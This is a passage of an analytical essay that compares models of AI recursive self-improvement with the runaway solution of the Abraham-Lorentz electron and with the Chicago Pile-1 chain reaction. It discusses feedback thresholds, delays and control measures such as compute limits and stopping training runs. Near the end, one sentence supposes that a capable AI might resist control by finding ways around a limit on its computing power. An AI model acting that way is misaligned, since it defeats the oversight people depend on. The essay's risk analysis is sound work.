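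The chain-reaction comparison comes from Yudkowsky, and the comparison with a black hole's horizon comes from Ord. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between RSI and the electron, so no critics have tested it.

### An electron pushed by its own radiation

An accelerating electron emits radiation, which carries away energy, so the electron's own field must exert a force on it. The physicists Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz found that this self-force depends on how quickly the acceleration changes. For an electron of mass m that moves much more slowly than light under an outside force F, their equation is

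ma = F + mτ da/dt

Here a is the acceleration and τ is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, roughly the time light takes to cross a proton. If there is no outside force, the equation becomes da/dt = a/τ, which has the solution

a(t) = a₀e^(t/τ)

This is the growth equation with p = 1, so the acceleration runs away but does not become infinite in finite time. An electron with an initial acceleration of 1 metre per second squared would pass the speed of light in less than 10⁻²¹ seconds, although the equation is not valid at such speeds. Shaw (2022) points out in *Elimination of Pathological Solutions of the Abraham-Lorentz Equation of Motion* that these runaways violate conservation of energy.

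In ordinary mechanics, a particle's starting position and velocity determine its motion under a given force. The Abraham–Lorentz equation also requires a starting acceleration, and it allows the values that lead to a runaway.

### Dirac's condition on the future

Dirac (1938), in *Classical theory of radiating electrons*, used a version of the equation that also holds near the speed of light. To remove the runaways, he accepted only solutions in which the acceleration tends to zero in the distant future, as *Nonuniqueness of nonrunaway solutions of Abraham-Lorentz-Dirac equation in an external laser pulse* (2020) explains. With no outside force, this boundary condition leaves only a = 0, so the electron keeps a constant velocity.

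The condition has a strange effect when a force is present. Suppose a constant force F starts at time 0 and lasts much longer than τ. While it acts, the solution is

a(t) = F/m + (a₀ − F/m)e^(t/τ)

where a₀ is the acceleration at the moment the force starts. If the electron had no acceleration until then, a₀ would be zero and the electron would run away in the opposite direction to the force. To avoid a runaway, a₀ has to be almost exactly F/m.

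But before time 0 there was no force, so the acceleration could only reach F/m by growing as e^(t/τ). It was 0.7% of F/m at five τ before the force arrived and 37% at one τ before. Physicists call this pre-acceleration. *Radiation reaction in strong fields from an alternative perspective* (2014) notes that, more generally, the acceleration at any moment depends on the force still to come. Dirac's condition therefore restores the conservation of energy but violates causality. The pre-acceleration is too brief for any experiment to detect, and quantum effects already matter at much longer times.

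The condition is also hard to use in calculations. According to *Charged particle motion and radiation in strong electromagnetic fields* (2021), the solutions it allows are unstable, so any small deviation from them grows. On a computer that works to 16 digits, rounding error grows as large as the acceleration after about 37τ. The condition can also fail to pick out a single solution when a laser pulse hits the electron.

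### Landau and Lifshitz's alternative

Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz avoided both problems by using the self-force only where it is small. In that case ma is nearly equal to F, so da/dt is nearly equal to (dF/dt)/m. Putting this into the self-force gives

ma = F + τ dF/dt

Now the acceleration is zero whenever there is no force, and it depends only on the present force and how quickly that force is changing. The equation is reliable if the force changes little during one τ. For a force that oscillates as fast as green light, the self-force is only about one part in 40 million of the outside force.

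Shaw asks how an approximation can do better than the equation it approximates. It can because the Abraham–Lorentz equation is itself an approximation. In *The Lorentz-Dirac and Landau-Lifshitz equations from the perspective of modern renormalization theory*, Nakhleh (2012) derives the equation's relativistic version from the laws of electromagnetism by keeping the first few terms of a series. The terms he drops are negligible only if the motion changes slowly compared with τ. In a runaway, the self-force is the only force acting, so it is no longer a small correction. The dropped terms then matter, and the assumption used to derive the equation fails.

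*Radiation-Reaction Force on a Small Charged Body to Second Order* (2017) adds that Landau and Lifshitz's substitution changes the equation by no more than the equation's existing errors. Zhang (2013), in *Pre-acceleration from Landau-Lifshitz Series*, found that carrying the substitution to every order generally gives a divergent series, and that summing the series by other means brings back the runaways and the pre-acceleration.

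The electron's runaway gets faster as the self-force gets weaker, which is another sign that it is spurious. Halving τ halves the self-force at a given da/dt but doubles the growth rate, 1/τ. Nakhleh cites a closely related test by the physicist Homi Bhabha, who proposed discarding solutions that do not behave smoothly as τ approaches zero.

The blow-up in the RSI growth equation doesn't have this defect. With β = 0.4, k = 0.7 and a starting value of 1, it comes after 7 years if λ is 0.6, after 14 years if λ is 0.5, and never if λ is 0.4. Weaker feedback delays the runaway and then removes it, as one would expect of a real effect. The infinity is still unphysical, but we can't dismiss the growth that leads up to it for the same reason physicists dismiss the electron's runaway growth.

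### Chicago Pile-1

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made self-sustaining chain reaction in a stack of graphite and uranium at the University of Chicago. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the previous one. Physicists write it as k, but here it is M, because k already stands for the pace of AI progress. The number of neutrons grows if M is above 1, and each chain dies out if M is below 1.

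Yudkowsky described the nuclear pile in a 2008 essay, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, and called it an "inexact analogy" to self-improving AI. In 2013 he wrote that he intended no argument by analogy. He used the pile to show that a tiny change in the strength of a feedback loop can determine whether growth levels off or continues.

Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, gives M as about 1.0006 with all the neutron-absorbing cadmium removed, and the doubling time of the intensity as about a minute. Yudkowsky gives a doubling time of two minutes. The discrepancy may come from Fermi's statement that the "relaxation time" was about two minutes. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* defines relaxation time as the time to double, but physicists normally mean the time to grow by a factor of e, or 2.72. By the physicists' definition, the intensity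 would double every 83 seconds. The intensity may also have grown more slowly in the first run because the last rod was not fully out.

Over the 28 minutes of the first run, doubling every two minutes multiplies the intensity by about 16,000, while doubling every minute multiplies it by about 270 million.

### How delayed neutrons slowed the pile

Most neutrons are prompt, which means that they leave the splitting atom almost immediately. About 0.65% are delayed, because they come from fragments that take time to decay. *Time-dependent Monte Carlo in fissile systems with beta-delayed neutron precursors* (2021) puts the average time per generation at about 0.08 seconds once the delayed neutrons are included, which corresponds to an average delay of about 12 seconds for each of them. The doubling time is then

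0.693 × 0.08/0.0006 = 92 seconds

Yudkowsky estimates that the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second if all had been prompt. That implies a generation time of about 0.0001 seconds, so the delayed neutrons slowed the growth roughly 800-fold. Neutrons in graphite can last ten times as long, which would make the slowdown about 80-fold.

The delay protects the operator only while prompt neutrons alone cannot sustain the reaction. The table treats prompt and delayed neutrons separately, with prompt generations of 0.0001 seconds, so its first figure differs slightly from the 92 seconds above.

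| M | Doubling time | Doubling time if all neutrons were prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 84 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| 1.003 | 10 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 1.006 | 0.9 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 1.01 | 0.02 seconds | 0.007 seconds |

Raising M by less than 1% makes the reaction about 4,000 times as fast. Once M passes about 1.0065, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves, so it no longer has to wait for the delayed ones. According to *Critical Assemblies* (2021), the reactors of early 1945 all relied on delayed neutrons, while a nuclear weapon has to work with prompt neutrons alone.

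Yudkowsky applies the same distinction to AI. In his "intelligence combustion" scenario, returns on improvement are only slightly above the threshold, and AI speeds up the world economy gradually. In his "intelligence explosion" scenario, the AI is "prompt critical", so it can reinvest its gains quickly by rewriting software or acquiring existing hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

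*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, emphasises how narrow the margin is between a useful reactor and an explosion. That margin is narrow because so few of uranium's neutrons are delayed, so we can't infer the margin for AI from it. If half of the feedback in AI research had to pass through slow steps such as chip production, the total R would have to reach 2 before the fast half could sustain itself. A company would need to measure the fast and slow loops separately to know its margin.

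### Thresholds that are hard to see

A nuclear pile below the threshold still multiplies neutrons. Each stray neutron produces an average of M more, which produce M² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − M). The same formula, with R in place of M, gives the pace at which AI progress settles when R is below 1, because each gain produces another R times as large. Both the neutron total and the pace of progress rise without limit as M or R approaches 1.

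But the system also takes longer to settle. For example, suppose two piles start with only a steady trickle of stray neutrons and have an average generation of 0.08 seconds. The first has M = 0.9994 and the second has M = 1.0006. After one minute, they contain about 600 and 950 times as many neutrons as the trickle alone would maintain. After ten minutes, the first has almost stopped growing at about 1,650 times, while the second has reached about 148,000 times and will keep doubling.

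Fermi reported that when one of the control strips was a centimetre from its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours, so an operator who watched for a few minutes would have seen almost no change. Burtsev likewise finds that the rate at which AI gains amplify passes smoothly through zero as R rises past 1. Thresholds and delays therefore occur in both uranium and AI, at least in the models, and in both cases a threshold is hard to see in a short record.

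### An infinity that Fermi used

Fermi's team also worked with a formula that became infinite. As they added layers to the pile, they measured the neutron intensity at its centre. They expected the steady intensity to approach infinity as the pile approached the threshold, so Fermi plotted the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the intensity, which would fall to zero there.

| Layer | Intensity | Radius squared ÷ intensity |
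|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no steady level | – |

A straight line through the last two numbers reaches zero at about layer 56. The team added cadmium strips well before then, so the pile did not start by accident when they finished layer 57. *Piles of piles* (2020) reports that Fermi ran the pile for 28 minutes and then estimated its power at about half a watt. The intensity stayed finite. The formula assumed that the pile would settle at a steady level, and it gave infinity at the point beyond which no such level existed.

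An infinity in an AI growth model can be a warning in the same way. A company could try a version of Fermi's plot, though there seems to be no published attempt. If feedback multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − R) once the pace settles, the reciprocal of that multiplier is 1 − R, which falls to zero at the threshold. To calculate the multiplier, the company would have to know the pace without feedback and give the actual pace time to settle, and both are hard while models change every few months.

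The plot is also inaccurate when used too early. A line through the numbers for layers 15 and 29 reaches zero at layer 49, seven layers too soon. Fermi's team could correct this by measuring again after each new layer, while nothing dangerous could yet happen.

### Nobody can set a condition on the future

Dirac could impose a condition on the distant future because his equation did not fix the starting acceleration. In the RSI growth equation, today's capability already determines the whole curve, so such a condition can't be used to choose between solutions.

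No one could enforce a rule that AI capability must remain bounded forever except through measures that act on research now, such as a limit on compute, a test that a model has to pass, or a way to stop a training run. Fermi's pile had safety rods that responded to a present measurement rather than a forecast. Magnets held the rods out of the pile, and if the intensity passed a set level, the magnets released them and weights pulled them in.

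A constraint of this kind also has to act faster than the system grows. If the rods took one second to drop, an intensity that doubled every 84 seconds would rise by less than 1% in that time. An intensity that doubled every 0.02 seconds would rise by a factor of about 10¹⁵ (50 doublings), unless the pile destroyed itself first.

People act on what they expect to happen, as when companies build data centres now because they think AI will be valuable later. This can look like pre-acceleration, but expectations can be wrong, whereas Dirac's electron responds to the actual future force. Some economic models assume that people foresee the future perfectly, and economists use conditions on the distant future to rule out absurd solutions, such as asset prices that rise forever for no reason. These conditions select among a model's solutions but don't constrain how real people behave.

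### Derived equations and fitted ones

Physicists can reject the electron's runaway with confidence because they know where the equation comes from. *A Rigorous Derivation of Electromagnetic Self-force* (2009) derives the self-force as a small correction to the ordinary motion of a charged body, and no runaway appears. The derivation also shows when the correction is small enough to trust.

Growth laws for AI have no such derivation. Researchers estimate λ and β from past data or, like Burtsev, choose values to illustrate different kinds of behaviour. No underlying law determines the range of capability over which these values hold, and they could stop holding long before the predicted capability becomes infinite, as happened with von Foerster's population curve.

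The lack of a derivation also makes it hard to borrow Landau and Lifshitz's method. The equivalent for AI would treat feedback as a small correction to the progress people would have made anyway. It would count only the first round of gains, so the pace would be 1 + R times the pace without feedback, instead of the 1/(1 − R) times that comes from counting every round.

| R | First round only | All rounds |
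|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 0.42 | 1.42 | 1.72 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | runs away |

The shortcut works well at 0.1, the low end of Naam's estimate. At 0.42, the value that METR's main estimate implies if the pace has settled, it misses two fifths of the speed-up. At 1.2, it gives a harmless-looking answer even though the loop is running away. The shortcut is safe for an electron because physicists know that the self-force is tiny in ordinary conditions. Whether the feedback in AI is small is still in dispute, so using the shortcut to remove the runaway would assume that it is.

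One reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay made a similar criticism of the chain-reaction comparison. Fermi had a precise mechanism, stated his predictions in advance and confirmed them by experiment. Yudkowsky had no mathematical model that could quantify an AI take-off, so in this reader's view the story supported only the claim that a take-off was plausible. Yudkowsky later agreed that nobody should expect Fermi-style precision about AI.

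Calculations based on well-understood physics can still be wrong if they leave something out. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the Castle Bravo test of a thermonuclear weapon. The test had three times the expected yield because the designers, whose equations were sound, had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not react.

### A system that changes its own properties

The chain reaction could not change how uranium-235 splits. The uranium behaved the same way in layer 57 of Fermi's pile as in layer 15, so he could test samples in advance and extrapolate from smaller piles. The pile as a whole did vary a little, and its operators occasionally moved a rod by a centimetre or two, mainly to compensate for changes in air pressure.

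In RSI, each improvement changes the system that makes the next one. Yudkowsky notes that a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code repeatedly, so each round requires a new invention. The next improvement may be harder to find, or it may make many others possible. Even a perfect measurement of R over the last three models could therefore be wrong for the next one. An adaptive controller that raises its own gain is a closer comparison in this respect, though its designer still chooses the rule for changing the gain.

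A capable AI with goals of its own might also resist control, for example by looking for ways around a limit on its computing power. Uranium bricks, as Yudkowsky notes, will not try to push a cadmium rod back out of the heap. Whether an AI would resist depends on its goals and abilities, which neither M nor R describes.

### Finite growth can still be enormous

A real chain reaction can't become infinite, because it runs out of fuel. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms. A reaction that starts with one neutron and doubles with each generation would use them all up in about 80 generations. Fermi's report gives the energy of each fission as 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, so the total would be about 8 × 10¹³ joules, equivalent to roughly 20,000 tons of TNT. A real weapon can destroy a city even though it blows itself apart before using all its fuel.

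If Anyone Builds It makes this point in an imaginary dialogue. One character argues that stacking uranium must be safe because every such process eventually reaches a limit. The other replies that a bullet can pierce skin even though its speed also has a limit.

The electron could be a misleading comparison for AI, because a free electron does not accelerate at all, so physicists can discard the whole runaway solution and not just its end. In a uranium chain reaction, the exponential curve describes the growth well until the fuel heats up, spreads out or runs low. A limit on AI could likewise leave most of the growth before it intact.
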